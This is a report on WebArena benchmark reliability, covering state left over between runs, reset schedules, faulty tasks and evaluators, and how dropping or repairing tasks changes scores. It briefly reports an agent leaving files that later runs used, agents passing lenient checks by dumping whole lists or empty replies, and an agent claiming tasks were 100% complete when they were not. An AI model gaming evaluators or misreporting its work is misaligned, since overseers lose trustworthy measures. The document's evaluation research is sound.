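The agent's browser usually runs outside the site's container, so resetting the site doesn't clear the browser's cookies, open tabs or stored data, which may include a list of recently viewed products. If the harness reuses the browser, the next agent can see traces of an earlier task. Starting a new browser profile for each task avoids this.

An agent may also keep its own notes or files. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. During a cybersecurity test, an agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used. Resetting a website would not remove such files if the agent had saved them on another computer.

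Clocks are another likely source of differences. A container takes the time from the computer it runs on, so a reset restores the old orders but not the old date. A filter for orders from the past month could return several results one year and none the next.

A reset can't control services that run elsewhere. If the original map relied on an outside server for place searches, replacing the map's containers would not have restored that server. Some benchmarks can't replace their sites. *SCUBA* (2025), which tests agents on Salesforce's business software, reverses the settings that each task is expected to change, so unexpected changes could remain.

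*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a more thorough method that also saves the browser's memory and running programs, and restores them to the same point in the middle of a task. The task may still behave differently after a restore if it involves outside services or delayed events.

A website may finish a job after the agent has stopped. GitLab, for example, copies projects in the background, so an evaluator that checks too early may miss a copy that appears a few seconds later. If nobody replaces the container, the copy may also appear during the next task.

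Casheekar and Tangirala showed that one run can change the result of the next, using a small test service and fixed commands instead of a language model. Run A sent the service a value, which the service saved either immediately or after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Run B then started and set its own value. B failed in all 150 pairs with a delay because A's value overwrote B's. B was unaffected in the 50 pairs without a delay.

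They then waited for A's command to finish, restored the service and checked its value before starting B. B was unaffected in all 200 pairs. Because Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays to create the problem, the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does. It also shows why the timing of a reset matters, since an old job that is still running when a harness restores a database may change the data again.

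Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. For WebArena, they found clear instructions for resetting the sites, but nothing about whether anything outside the sites is reset. They also found no rule for background jobs that are unfinished when scoring begins.

A group can catch some failed resets with simple checks. The original forum has 127,390 posts, so a higher count after a reset means a post from an earlier task remains. The group could also check that the cart is empty and that the customer's latest order is the same as in the original data.

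### How often to reset

Suppose a group runs each of three agents through all 812 tasks five times. The table assumes that a reset takes one minute, the upper end of Zhou and colleagues' estimate for one site, and that all the sites restart at the same time.

| When the group resets the sites | Number of resets | Total reset time | What can still carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each agent | 3 | 3 minutes | Changes between tasks and between an agent's five runs |
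| Before each run of the 812 tasks | 15 | 15 minutes | Changes between tasks in the same run |
| Before each task | 12,180 | 203 hours | Changes outside the sites |

Resetting before every run takes almost no time compared with running the agents, which need about 541 hours for the 12,180 tasks at 160 seconds per task. Feng and colleagues used this schedule. It gives each run the same starting point, but a misplaced post earlier in the run can still affect task 28.

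Resetting before every task would add more than a third to the total time. Zhou and colleagues expected resets to have a noticeable but small effect on the length of a test, which is reasonable if most tasks don't need one. Running five copies of the sites in parallel would shorten the wait to about 41 hours for the resets and about 108 for the tasks.

Reset time also varies by site. If the forum needs two to three minutes to start, a reset takes about as long as an average task. If every site could start in WEBSERV's 1.78 seconds, all 12,180 resets would take about six hours.

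A group can save time by resetting only the sites that the last task used. It can save more by skipping the reset after read-only tasks, but this is riskier because an agent that only has to look up a price may still put the product in the cart.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to reset everything before each task. *MacAgentBench* (2026), for example, starts a fresh container for each task, which is ready within 30 seconds, and deletes it afterwards. Resetting WebArena before each task would make the order of the tasks almost irrelevant and remove most of the need for a dependency graph.

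### The closest measurement so far

The closest available comparison comes from two benchmarks that don't use WebArena's sites. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same tasks under two conditions: either every task began in a fresh session, or the agent worked through a long sequence of tasks and kept its conversation and files.

The GAIA2 benchmark simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Changes to these apps carried over from task to task. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, the researchers restored the program's code before each task.

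Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well without resets, staying on average within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points of their normal scores. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average and did worse on both benchmarks.

Individual results could change even when the average barely moved. GPT-5.4's average on the programming problems fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of problems it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

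Files that agents left behind sometimes caused errors. In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent wrote a short program that read the contact list but stopped after 130 names, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether the list was longer. Across the three models, runs that used programs with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that used programs that checked they had read everything. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

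These results are a poor guide to the size of the effect on WebArena because the agents remembered their earlier conversations, whereas WebArena agents normally start each task without them. This memory may explain much of DeepSeek's loss, since the model also did worse on the programming problems, where the code was fresh each time.

Froger and colleagues arranged the GAIA2 tasks so that completing one correctly would never spoil a later one. In the part of the benchmark where agents must change data, they kept only 95 of the 160 tasks. WebArena's official procedure runs the full set, so its tasks may interfere with one another more often.

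To test this directly on WebArena, researchers could run one agent several times with a reset before every task and several times with a single reset at the start, keeping the task order the same. They should compare the results task by task, because false passes and false failures can cancel out in the overall score, as they do in the forum example.

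## How many WebArena tasks are faulty, and how is this known?

Published counts range from 71 faulty tasks out of 812 (9%) to 134 out of 684 (20%). Most reported faults cause false negatives, where the evaluator fails a correct run, but some cause false positives, where it passes an incorrect one. Few researchers have searched for false positives, so their number is much less certain.

### Kinds of fault

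Some of WebArena's reference answers are wrong. For example, Andreux and colleagues changed the answer to task 50 from 24 orders to 21 when they tested Surfer 2. An agent that counts the orders correctly fails the task under the original answer.

Other tasks have ambiguous wording. One group asks the agent to use the contact form to draft a message requesting a coupon from the shop's owner, but it is unclear whether the agent should also send the message. The evaluator looks for the text in the unsent form, so an agent that sends the message leaves the form empty and fails. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who built the web agent AgentOccam, write that every capable agent they tried would send the message unless told otherwise.

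Some tasks that WebArena labels as impossible can be done. One asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the shop can't sort by rating and the category contains too many products. Miyai and colleagues describe an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating and was marked as failing. A label like this depends on how much browsing the annotator thought reasonable, and a more persistent agent can prove it wrong. Annotators for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, similarly considered it impossible to switch Chrome to Korean because they saw no language menu, but Surfer 2 did it with terminal commands.

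An evaluator can be too strict even when the reference answer is right. Task 254 requires a phone number, and the original check accepts only the digits 4125785000, so an agent that answers "The phone number is 4125785000" fails. In task 583, the evaluator requires the forum description to contain "Cat parents & plan lovers", so an agent that corrects "plan" to "plant" fails. In task 261, the shop shows the same page of headphones at two web addresses, but the evaluator accepts only one.

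Yang and colleagues also concluded from the code that no answer, not even the reference answer, could pass five of the tasks (16 to 20). Each task requires a driving time and a walking time. The evaluator splits the reference answer in two and uses a language model to compare the agent's whole answer with each half. The model grades the answer as partially correct, which scores zero.

Evaluators that are too lenient mostly search for a phrase and ignore the rest of the answer. For example, one task asks for the name and email address linked to a phone number. An agent that pasted in the shop's entire customer list would pass, because the list contains both. Zhu, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They also found that on impossible tasks, the language model that grades the answers accepts an empty reply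 as correct, so an agent can pass by doing nothing.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the introduction to its revised benchmark, describes another kind of false positive. An agent asked to look up data opens the right page but never reports the data. The run still passes if the original evaluator checks only which page the agent reached.

### Counts of faulty tasks

Yang and colleagues corrected WebArena before testing AgentOccam and published their changes task by task. The changes cover 82 tasks, a tenth of the benchmark. They found a typing error, a wrong answer or a mistake in the evaluator's definition in 34 of these tasks, and an unsuitable type of check in 54. Six tasks appear in both groups. They left ambiguous tasks such as the coupon message unchanged because they wanted to make the smallest reasonable changes.

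Andreux and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's tasks by hand and corrected 71 of them. Some had only a spelling mistake, such as "canlled" for "cancelled", while others had logical errors that could change the verdict. The 71 probably include few tasks whose only fault was an over-strict text match, because they had replaced text matching with language-model judges.

Miyai and colleagues ran the BrowserGym agent with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 684 tasks that don't use the map. They then reviewed the 229 tasks that all three agents failed and judged 134 of them to be faulty, which is 58.5% of the reviewed tasks and about 20% of the 684.

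They sorted the 134 tasks into 75 with annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, and 59 with evaluation problems. A common evaluation problem was an exact match on a task that never told the agent to give only the answer. The annotation errors were spread across the sites:

| Site | Tasks with annotation errors |
|---|---|
| Shop admin panel | 21 |
| GitLab | 19 |
| Shop | 15 |
| Forum | 12 |
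| Tasks on several sites | 8 |

### Counts of wrong verdicts

A faulty task doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. In the phone number task, an agent that gives only the digits rightly passes, and one that never finds the number rightly fails. Researchers therefore have to check the verdicts on actual runs to measure how faults affect a score.

The most detailed check of this kind is *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, published in October 2026 by the Japanese company Techtouch and the Institute of Science Tokyo. It tested GPT-5.5 on all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks in four settings. In every setting, the agent had a memory aid that recorded after each action what had changed and what remained to be done. In two settings, it also had a written guide to the relevant procedure, without the answer. The agent could take up to 15 or 25 actions, depending on the setting.

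The original evaluator scored every run, and human reviewers then examined every failure. They overturned a failure only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements and that the evaluator had rejected the run because of formatting, an overly strict text match or another documented limitation. They didn't accept incomplete answers or partly completed forms.

The reviewers gave most weight to the state of the website, followed by screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. The agent's own notes came last and could never override the other evidence, which was sensible because the notes were sometimes wrong. In seven of the 102 failures that stood after the review in the best setting, the agent had written that the task was 100% complete.

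The results were as follows:

| Setting | Action limit | Original passes | Passes after review | Failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| Memory aid and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| Memory aid | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| Memory aid and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The same researchers also ran a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, with a limit of 25 actions. It passed 23 tasks without the memory aid and 31 with it, but nobody reviewed its failures.

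Across the four GPT-5.5 settings, the reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or one in ten. If all the original passes were correct, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 239 runs and the evaluator rejected 20% of them.

The review also changed how the settings compared. With only the memory aid, the agent originally passed 43 tasks with a limit of 25 actions and 49 with a limit of 15. After the review, the counts were 57 and 58. The evaluator had rejected more correct runs under the higher limit.

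These rates may not apply to stronger agents. GPT-5.5 passed about 30% of the tasks under these short limits, while the leading systems pass more than 70% of the full benchmark. The researchers also ran each task only once per setting, and they suspect that leftover state from an earlier run affected at least one task.

*WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 tasks in the broadest audit. According to the abstract, its repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% for one baseline agent. The abstract does not make clear whether this is a relative reduction or a fall of 11 percentage points.

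The two readings of the figure give very different results. Suppose the original evaluators wrongly fail 100 of an agent's 812 runs. A relative reduction of 11% in these false negatives would correct 11 runs and raise the score by 1.4 points, while a fall of 11 percentage points, measured over all the tasks, would correct 89 runs. The wording suggests a relative reduction, but it would be surprising if almost nine in ten false negatives remained after a full audit. Until the developers clarify the figure, it is weak evidence about the size of the problem.

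Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten of them, including WebArena. They estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%, because it ignores extra content in answers and relies on an unvalidated language-model judge.

Their criticism of the judge is slightly too strong, since Zhou and colleagues did check 40 of its verdicts. They found only one error, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%, so the check is weak evidence of the judge's reliability.

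WebArena's evaluators can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. These errors can offset each other, so an agent's total score could be roughly right even if many tasks are graded incorrectly.

### Why the audits disagree

The counts differ largely because the groups defined faults differently. Miyai and colleagues included ambiguous tasks, which Yang and colleagues deliberately left unchanged. They also included 59 evaluation problems, many of which Andreux and colleagues would have solved by changing the evaluator. Without those 59, Miyai and colleagues' count is 75, close to the 71 tasks that Andreux and colleagues corrected, but this may be a coincidence because Miyai and colleagues reviewed only a third of the non-map tasks.

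Miyai and colleagues' method also misses some faults. If one of the three agents gave only the digits of a phone number, it passed, and they never reviewed the over-strict check. Tasks with lenient evaluators are also likely to go unreviewed, because at least one agent tends to pass them. The 455 tasks they didn't review probably contain more faults, so the true number could be well above 134.

Because the review covered only failures, it could only raise the WebArena-Lite scores. Nobody checked the 51 original passes in the best setting. If five of them were false positives, the corrected score would be 35.2% instead of 38.2%. cotomi Act's annotators did find such errors.

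*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic verdicts on web agents' runs with those of human experts, and found that rule-based evaluators often reported fewer successes than the experts did. This is some evidence that false negatives are the bigger problem.

All of these groups also had some interest in the outcome. Yang and colleagues and Andreux and colleagues were both testing their own agents. Miyai and colleagues were introducing a new benchmark, which is easier to justify if the old one has many errors. ServiceNow maintains the revised version of WebArena. The WebArena-Lite audit came from the group that designed the memory aid being tested.

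Even developers acting in good faith naturally look hardest at the tasks their own agent failed, and each correction to those tasks can add a pass to its score. A rival agent may have failed other faulty tasks that nobody checked.

To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues ran a competing agent, SteP, with the same corrected evaluators. They also report that AgentOccam outperformed the earlier agents even when they counted every task with a modified evaluator as a failure for AgentOccam. Andreux and colleagues published Surfer 2's score without their task corrections, which was about two points lower than the corrected score.

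Groups that agree a task is faulty may still repair it differently. For task 293, Andreux and colleagues replaced the server's address with a placeholder, while Yang and colleagues kept the address but allowed extra words around the answer. The same answer could therefore pass one corrected version of the task and fail the other.

A more reliable audit would use a random sample of passes and failures from several agents. Two people would judge each run without knowing which agent produced it or whether the evaluator had passed it. A sample of 200 passes and 200 failures would be enough to estimate each error rate to within about seven percentage points at worst, and more precisely if errors are rare.

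### Language-model judges and fixed rules

Simple text matching causes many of WebArena's faults. Andreux and colleagues replaced it with language-model judges, while ServiceNow kept rule-based checks but made them more flexible.

The main argument for using a language model as a judge is that it can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "December 15th" when the reference answer is "Dec 15th". It can also reject a customer list that merely contains the right name. Andreux and colleagues count 176 WebArena tasks whose checks search for required phrases, which can be too lenient, and 45 whose checks require an exact match, which can be too strict.

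But Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of model-based judges at 5–10%, which is larger than the gaps between the leading agents. They also found that their agent's built-in judge varied substantially between calls, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

To reduce such errors, they scored each WebArena answer with five calls to GPT-4.1 and took the majority verdict. If each call had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But calls to the same model are unlikely to be independent, because if GPT-4.1 misinterprets a task once, it may well do so in all five calls, and then voting won't correct the error.

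A judge's verdict also depends on its prompt. With the original WebArena prompt, the judge checks whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference answer. Yang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the judge checks for the key points instead and accepts extra information that doesn't contradict them. A long answer could fail with the first prompt and pass with the second, even with the same judge model.

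A language model used as a judge may also be biased. The WebArena-Lite audit cites earlier studies in which language models favoured their own output or were influenced by the order of the answers. A judge that favours its own output could give an advantage to agents built on the same model.

Fixed rules always produce the same result on the same record, and they cost almost nothing to run. In WebArena Verified, the agent must fill in a short form stating the type of task it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found. The evaluator converts the data to a standard format before comparing it with the reference answer. In a task where the agent must find the number of successful orders in each month, "Jan", "January" and "january" all count as the same month.

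The form also makes it harder to pass an impossible task by accident. Instead of answering "N/A", the agent has to choose a specific reason, such as finding nothing or lacking permission. For tasks that change a website, the evaluator checks the requests the browser sent, so the agent can't pass just by claiming success.

Fixed rules require someone to anticipate every acceptable answer. If the developers forget a valid date format, correct runs that use it will fail. The form can also cause new false negatives, because an agent that finds the right data but reports the wrong type of task still fails. If several forum sections are reasonable for a post, no rule can determine which is "most appropriate", so the developers have to reword the task or accept more than one section.

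Fixed rules are probably the better way to grade most WebArena tasks, because the answers are usually names, numbers, dates or changes to a website. A language-model judge is more useful for free-text answers, if the developers publish its exact version and prompt and compare a large sample of its verdicts with human verdicts.

Neither method helps if the reference answer is wrong. If an agent answers 21 orders and the reference answer is 24, a judge that compares the two will normally fail the agent's answer, just as a fixed rule would.

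### Do faults limit scores to about 80%?

Miyai and colleagues concluded from their review that WebArena scores would level off at around 80%. If the 134 faulty tasks are impossible to pass, an agent can pass at most 550 of the 684 non-map tasks, or 80.4%.

The WebArena-Lite audit leads to a similar figure. If evaluators reject 20% of correct runs, an agent that completes every task will score 80%. These false negatives matter more as agents improve. At that rate, an agent that completes 15% of the tasks would lose three points, while one that completes 90% would lose 18.

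However, an agent can pass many faulty tasks, for example by giving only the digits of a phone number or leaving the coupon message unsent. WebArena's tasks and reference answers are public, so developers can learn which answers the evaluators accept and adjust their prompts. They could even train an agent to give the wrong answers that the evaluators mark as correct. Of the tasks described above, only tasks 16 to 20 seem impossible to pass, and they make up 0.6% of the benchmark.

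Miyai and colleagues also point out that BrowserGym's WebArena score hardly rose when the model was changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but this isn't good evidence of a limit at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed the 229 tasks under review, so neither can have passed more than 66.5% of the 684 tasks in those runs. Their scores levelled off at least 14 points below the supposed limit, and other agents have since done better.

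No system on Steel.dev's tracker has reached 80% on the full benchmark in a single attempt, and progress has slowed since February 2026. WebTactix still led the tracker that autumn, and cotomi Act's score in May was only slightly higher. This is the pattern to expect near a limit, but the remaining tasks may also be hard, or developers may have moved on to newer benchmarks.

Surfer 2's pass@10 of 84.9% is above the supposed limit but doesn't disprove it, because Andreux and colleagues had corrected 71 tasks and replaced the text matching. Surfer 2 passed about 689 tasks. If it passed all 71 corrected tasks only because of the corrections, it would have passed about 618 (76%) without them.

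Today's agents probably still fail many WebArena tasks for reasons other than faults in the benchmark. The developers of WebArena Verified tried to remove those faults, so scores there should be much higher if faults were the main cause of failure. For example, an agent that scores 74% on the original benchmark would really be completing about 92% of the tasks if the evaluators rejected a fifth of its correct runs. The best WebArena Verified score in the NorthCUA comparison is only 73.9%. Some of this gap may be due to stricter checks, which remove false positives, and the agents compared are not the ones that lead on the original benchmark.

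An agent may well score above 80% on the original WebArena eventually. Its developers should then publish its results on the tasks with known faults, since a high pass rate on those could mean the agent has learned to satisfy the evaluators instead of following the instructions.

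## What happens to a score when tasks are dropped or corrected?

A research group that finds a broken task can count it as a failure, drop it, repair it or report it separately. This choice can change a score by several percentage points even if the agent's behavior stays the same. If the group drops tasks, readers can still calculate the agent's lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark.

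### Four ways to treat a broken task

Suppose an agent attempts all 812 WebArena tasks, and 80 of them are broken, a number close to the lower published counts. The agent passes 512 of the 732 sound tasks. It also passes 20 of the broken tasks under the original evaluators, and would pass 48 of them under repaired evaluators.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the benchmark unchanged | (512 + 20) / 812 | 65.5% |
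| Count broken tasks as failures | 512 / 812 | 63.1% |
| Drop them | 512 / 732 | 69.9% |
| Repair them | (512 + 48) / 812 | 69.0% |
| Report them separately | 512 / 732 and 20 / 80 | 69.9% on sound tasks, 25% on broken ones |

Counting broken tasks as failures gives the most cautious score and keeps the denominator at 812. Yang and colleagues used this method to check AgentOccam's lead. But even a perfect agent could score only 90.1% in this example.

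A group may also count tasks as failures without saying so. Feng and colleagues write that they excluded Wikipedia tasks, but they still calculate the score out of all 812 tasks. It is unclear whether their agent attempted the Wikipedia tasks with a working copy of the site or failed them because the site was missing.

Dropping tasks is simple, but groups that drop different tasks are no longer giving their agents the same test.

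Repairing tasks keeps every task in the benchmark but creates a new version of it. A group can rescore its saved runs if only the evaluator changes, but it has to run the agent again if a task's wording changes. Repairs can also lower a score. In early tests, Feng and colleagues found that WebArena Verified's checks caught some runs with badly formatted or invented answers that evaluators in the original style had passed.

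Reporting broken tasks separately lets readers decide whether to count them. *WebFovea* (2026) does this for 100 tasks on live websites. At least one version of its agent solved about 55 of them. Thirteen tasks had a reference answer that was outdated or used a different definition, and 16 were on sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach. The agent therefore solved about 55% of all the tasks, or about 77% of the 71 that remain without those two groups. Both percentages are approximate because some tasks belong to more than one group.

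### The possible range of the full score

Let *N* be the number of tasks in the full benchmark, *m* the number dropped and *p* the pass rate on the rest. The agent passed *p*(*N* − *m*) tasks. Its score on the full benchmark would be lowest if it failed every dropped task and highest if it passed them all:

- **Lowest:** *p*(*N* − *m*) / *N*
- **Highest:** (*p*(*N* − *m*) + *m*) / *N*

The distance between the two is *m*/*N*, so it depends only on the share of tasks dropped. Here are two invented results that look the same, one without the map tasks and one without the Wikipedia tasks:

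| Tasks dropped | Passes | Reported score | Possible score on all 812 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 that use the map | 410 of 684 | 59.9% | 50.5% to 66.3% |
| 23 that use Wikipedia | 473 of 789 | 59.9% | 58.3% to 61.1% |

On the full benchmark, the first agent could be 8.0 points ahead of the second or 10.6 points behind.

The extremes are unlikely, since few agents would pass all the map tasks or none of them. If the first agent passed between 50% and 70% of the 128 dropped tasks, its full score would be between 58.4% and 61.5%. This estimate is reasonable, but unlike the wider range, it depends on a guess about the agent's pass rate on the dropped tasks. Neither range allows for chance differences between runs.

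The effect of dropping tasks depends on how many are dropped and how hard the agent finds them. If *m* of the original *N* tasks are dropped, and the agent's pass rate is *r* on those tasks and *p* on the rest, its score changes by (*m*/*N*) × (*p* − *r*). The score rises if the agent did worse on the dropped tasks than on the rest, falls if it did better, and stays the same if it did equally well on both.

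*Back to Basics* (2026) scored one agent on full and shortened versions of two live-web benchmarks. On WebVoyager, dropping 107 of the 643 tasks raised the agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%, because it had passed only 17 of the 107. On Online-Mind2Web, dropping 20 of the 300 tasks raised its score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. These percentages imply that it had passed 4 of the 20, not far below its average.

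### Are the dropped tasks easier or harder?

Research groups usually drop WebArena tasks because a site doesn't work, so the dropped tasks share a site and are not a random sample. Whether dropping them raises or lowers the score depends on how well the agent does on that site compared with the others.

Of the 128 tasks that use the map, 109 use only the map and 19 combine it with another site. Several papers give separate scores for the map-only tasks. *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports them for its own agent and for AgentOccam on WebArena-Lite. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

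| Agent | Benchmark | Map-only tasks | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' agent, without site descriptions | WebArena Verified | 32.1% | 11.4% |
| NorthCUA-Pro | WebArena Verified | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| WebATLAS | WebArena-Lite | 42.3% | 66.9% |
| AgentOccam with Claude Sonnet 4 | WebArena-Lite | 23.1% | 52.5% |

Dropping the map-only tasks would lower the first agent's score by 2.8 points, raise AgentOccam's by 4.6, and raise NorthCUA-Pro's by only half a point. Two other sets of results in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* also show slightly lower pass rates on the map than elsewhere.

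It is unclear why the first agent did so much better on the map. The agent may have looked up some answers with its web tools instead of using the map's pages. The map may also have worked better on some groups' servers than on others. In any case, no single correction can turn a score without the map into a full WebArena score.

The Wikipedia tasks are probably harder than average. Feng and colleagues count 764 tasks that each use only the shop, the admin panel, GitLab, the forum or the map. The other 48 use more than one site, so all 23 Wikipedia tasks must be among them. NorthCUA-Pro passed only 35% of the multi-site tasks, and Feng and colleagues' agent passed one of the 48 at best.

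Kim and colleagues dropped the Wikipedia tasks and reported a best score of 67.9%, or 536 of 789. On all 812 tasks, the score would be between 66.0%, if their agent failed every dropped task, and 68.8%, if it passed them all. If it passed 35% of them, as NorthCUA-Pro did on multi-site tasks in general, it would score 67.0%.

### Dropping tasks after seeing the results

A missing site affects every agent that a group tests. Bias is more likely if developers look through their own agent's failures and drop the tasks they judge broken.

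Suppose two agents each pass 500 of the 812 tasks. The first agent's developers inspect its 312 failures, find 31 broken tasks and drop them. Their agent now scores 64.0% (500 of 781), while the second agent still scores 61.6%.

The comparison is still unfair if the rival is scored on the same 781 tasks. If the rival passed 15 of the 31 broken tasks, it loses those passes and scores 485 out of 781, or 62.1%. The first agent then leads by almost two points, even though the two tied on the full benchmark and every dropped task was broken.

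Reviewing several agents' failures reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Miyai and colleagues found their 134 faulty tasks among those that three agents had all failed. Dropping these tasks would leave each of the three agents with the same number of passes but reduce the total from 684 tasks to 550, so a score of 50% would become 62.2%. Another agent that had passed some of the 134 tasks would gain less.

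A fairer method is to decide which tasks to exclude before testing any agents. If developers discover a fault later, they can publish the scores with and without the affected tasks and list the task numbers.

### Surfer 2 with and without its corrections

Andreux and colleagues published both scores for Surfer 2. It passed 69.6% of WebArena's tasks with their 71 corrections and 67.4% without them.

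The difference of 2.2 points equals about 18 tasks, a quarter of the number corrected. That fraction is plausible because some corrections only fixed spelling, and an agent can still fail a repaired task. Andreux and colleagues don't say whether they rescored the same runs or ran the agent again. If each score came from a separate run, chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

For both figures, the GPT-4.1 judges replaced WebArena's original text matching. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the 71 corrections, but not the effect of changing the judge.

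Andreux and colleagues claim that even 67.4% beat the previous best result. The highest earlier score on Steel.dev's tracker is DeepSky Agent's 66.9%, from September 2025. The lead is half a point, or about four tasks, so a small advantage from the model judges could account for all of it.

Qwen-UI-Agent's developers corrected some of WebArena's reference answers and evaluators. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists a score of 73.6% for the agent's 27-billion-parameter version and 64.2% for another agent, Qwen-CUA. The corrections may explain part of the gap, but we can't tell how much without a score for Qwen-UI-Agent on the uncorrected tasks.

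Developers can get much the same benefit from changing the agent's prompt as from repairing a task. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) lists the instructions given to its Computer-Using Agent for each WebArena site. For the shopping site, OpenAI told the agent to draft emails without sending them, which settles the kind of ambiguity found in the coupon task. For the map site, it told the agent to write phone numbers as digits only, the format that the evaluator for task 254 requires.

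These instructions change neither the task list nor the evaluators, so the result looks like a score on the original benchmark. An agent without them has to guess what the evaluator will accept. OpenAI published its prompts, which at least lets other groups give their agents the same help.

### Subsets of WebArena

Some researchers use a fixed subset of WebArena tasks to save time or avoid faulty tasks. The table compares the full benchmark with two of these subsets. The WebArena-Lite figures are calculated from the percentages that Cheng and colleagues report.

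| Site | Full WebArena | WebArena-Lite | WebArena Verified Hard, as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 187 | 45 | 56 |
| Shop admin panel | 182 | 35 | 55 |
| GitLab | 180 | 30 | 57 |
| Forum | 106 | 19 | 42 |
| Map | 109 | 26 | 0 |
| More than one site | 48 | 10 | 48 |
| Total | 812 | 165 | 258 |

Liu and colleagues created **WebArena-Lite** in 2024 by selecting WebArena tasks for a smaller and cleaner test. Its mix of sites is similar to the full benchmark's, but its tasks may not be equally difficult. Cheng and colleagues justify using it partly by saying that many of the original tasks can't be done, since people completed only 78%. This overstates the problem, because about half of the failures were human error.

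**WebArena-Lite-v2** revises WebArena-Lite for agents that work from screenshots. Its developers found that several WebArena-Lite tasks were impossible or needed actions outside the set-up they were testing, and changed the benchmark to address this. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, although the names are easy to confuse.

**WebArena Verified Hard** is a subset of difficult tasks. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* page says the developers estimated each task's difficulty from runs by eight agents, taking into account how many steps the agents needed. They divided each site's tasks into categories and chose up to three of the hardest from each, or two if agents usually passed tasks in that category. They also included all 48 multi-site tasks but left out the map-only tasks because of "contamination issues", which the page doesn't explain.

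Multi-site tasks make up 19% of this subset and 6% of the full benchmark, so an agent that struggles to combine sites will score much lower on the subset. The selection may also be slightly unfair to the eight agents whose runs decided which tasks counted as hard, because some tasks were included partly due to bad luck in those runs that a new agent won't share.

The subset also has two published sizes. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* lists 137 tasks and an 83% cut in the cost of a test, which matches the reduction from 812 tasks to 137. The subset in the release has 258 tasks, which would cut the cost by about 68% if every task cost the same.

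Neither source explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the developers changed the selection rules after writing the abstract. The project's documentation already gave the figure of 258 in December 2025, the month they presented the paper. Adding the multi-site tasks can't be the whole explanation, since the released subset has 210 tasks even without them. Anyone who reports a score on WebArena Verified Hard should therefore give the number of tasks and the release they used.

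### Published comparisons that mix different tests

Two scores on a subset of WebArena are comparable if they use the same tasks and the same evaluators. A subset score isn't comparable with a score on all 812 tasks, even if both papers call the benchmark WebArena. Results from the original WebArena and WebArena Verified shouldn't be ranked together either.

Cheng and colleagues' table of WebArena-Lite results appears to include two agents that were tested on the full benchmark, WebPilot and Agent Workflow Memory. The table lists WebPilot's score on forum tasks as 65.1%. That would be 12.4 of WebArena-Lite's 19 forum tasks, which is impossible in a single run, but it matches 69 of the full benchmark's 106. WebPilot's scores on the other four sites also match whole numbers of tasks in the full benchmark. The apparent mistake doesn't affect the paper's main comparison, between WebATLAS (63.0%)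 and the agent Plan-and-Act (53.9%), because Plan-and-Act's score does come from WebArena-Lite.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* has a similar problem in its table of WebArena Verified scores. Claude Fable 5's 71.3% comes from the August release report for the model Qwen3.8-Max, and that report used "WebArena's official grader". This appears to mean the original evaluators, so NorthCUA-Pro's 2.6-point lead over Claude Fable 5 may partly reflect a different test. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is more reliable because NorthCUA's developers tested both models on WebArena Verified themselves.

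NorthCUA's developers were more careful with OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks. In their main table, they replaced OpenAI's partial-credit score of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered 82 of the tasks, with a result on the full set, 62.7%.

Comparisons with people can also mix task sets. OpenAI's *Computer Using Agent* page compares its agent's 58.1% on WebArena with a human score of 78.2%, but the human score comes from a sample with one task per template. This sample may be easier than the full benchmark. Feng and colleagues used recordings of people completing 179 tasks, and without access to the recordings, their agent passed 19.6% of those tasks and 12.6% of the other 633. cotomi Act also did better on the tasks from the human study than on the full benchmark. People might therefore score below 78% on the full set of 812 tasks, and the real gap between them and OpenAI's agent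 was probably smaller than 20 points.

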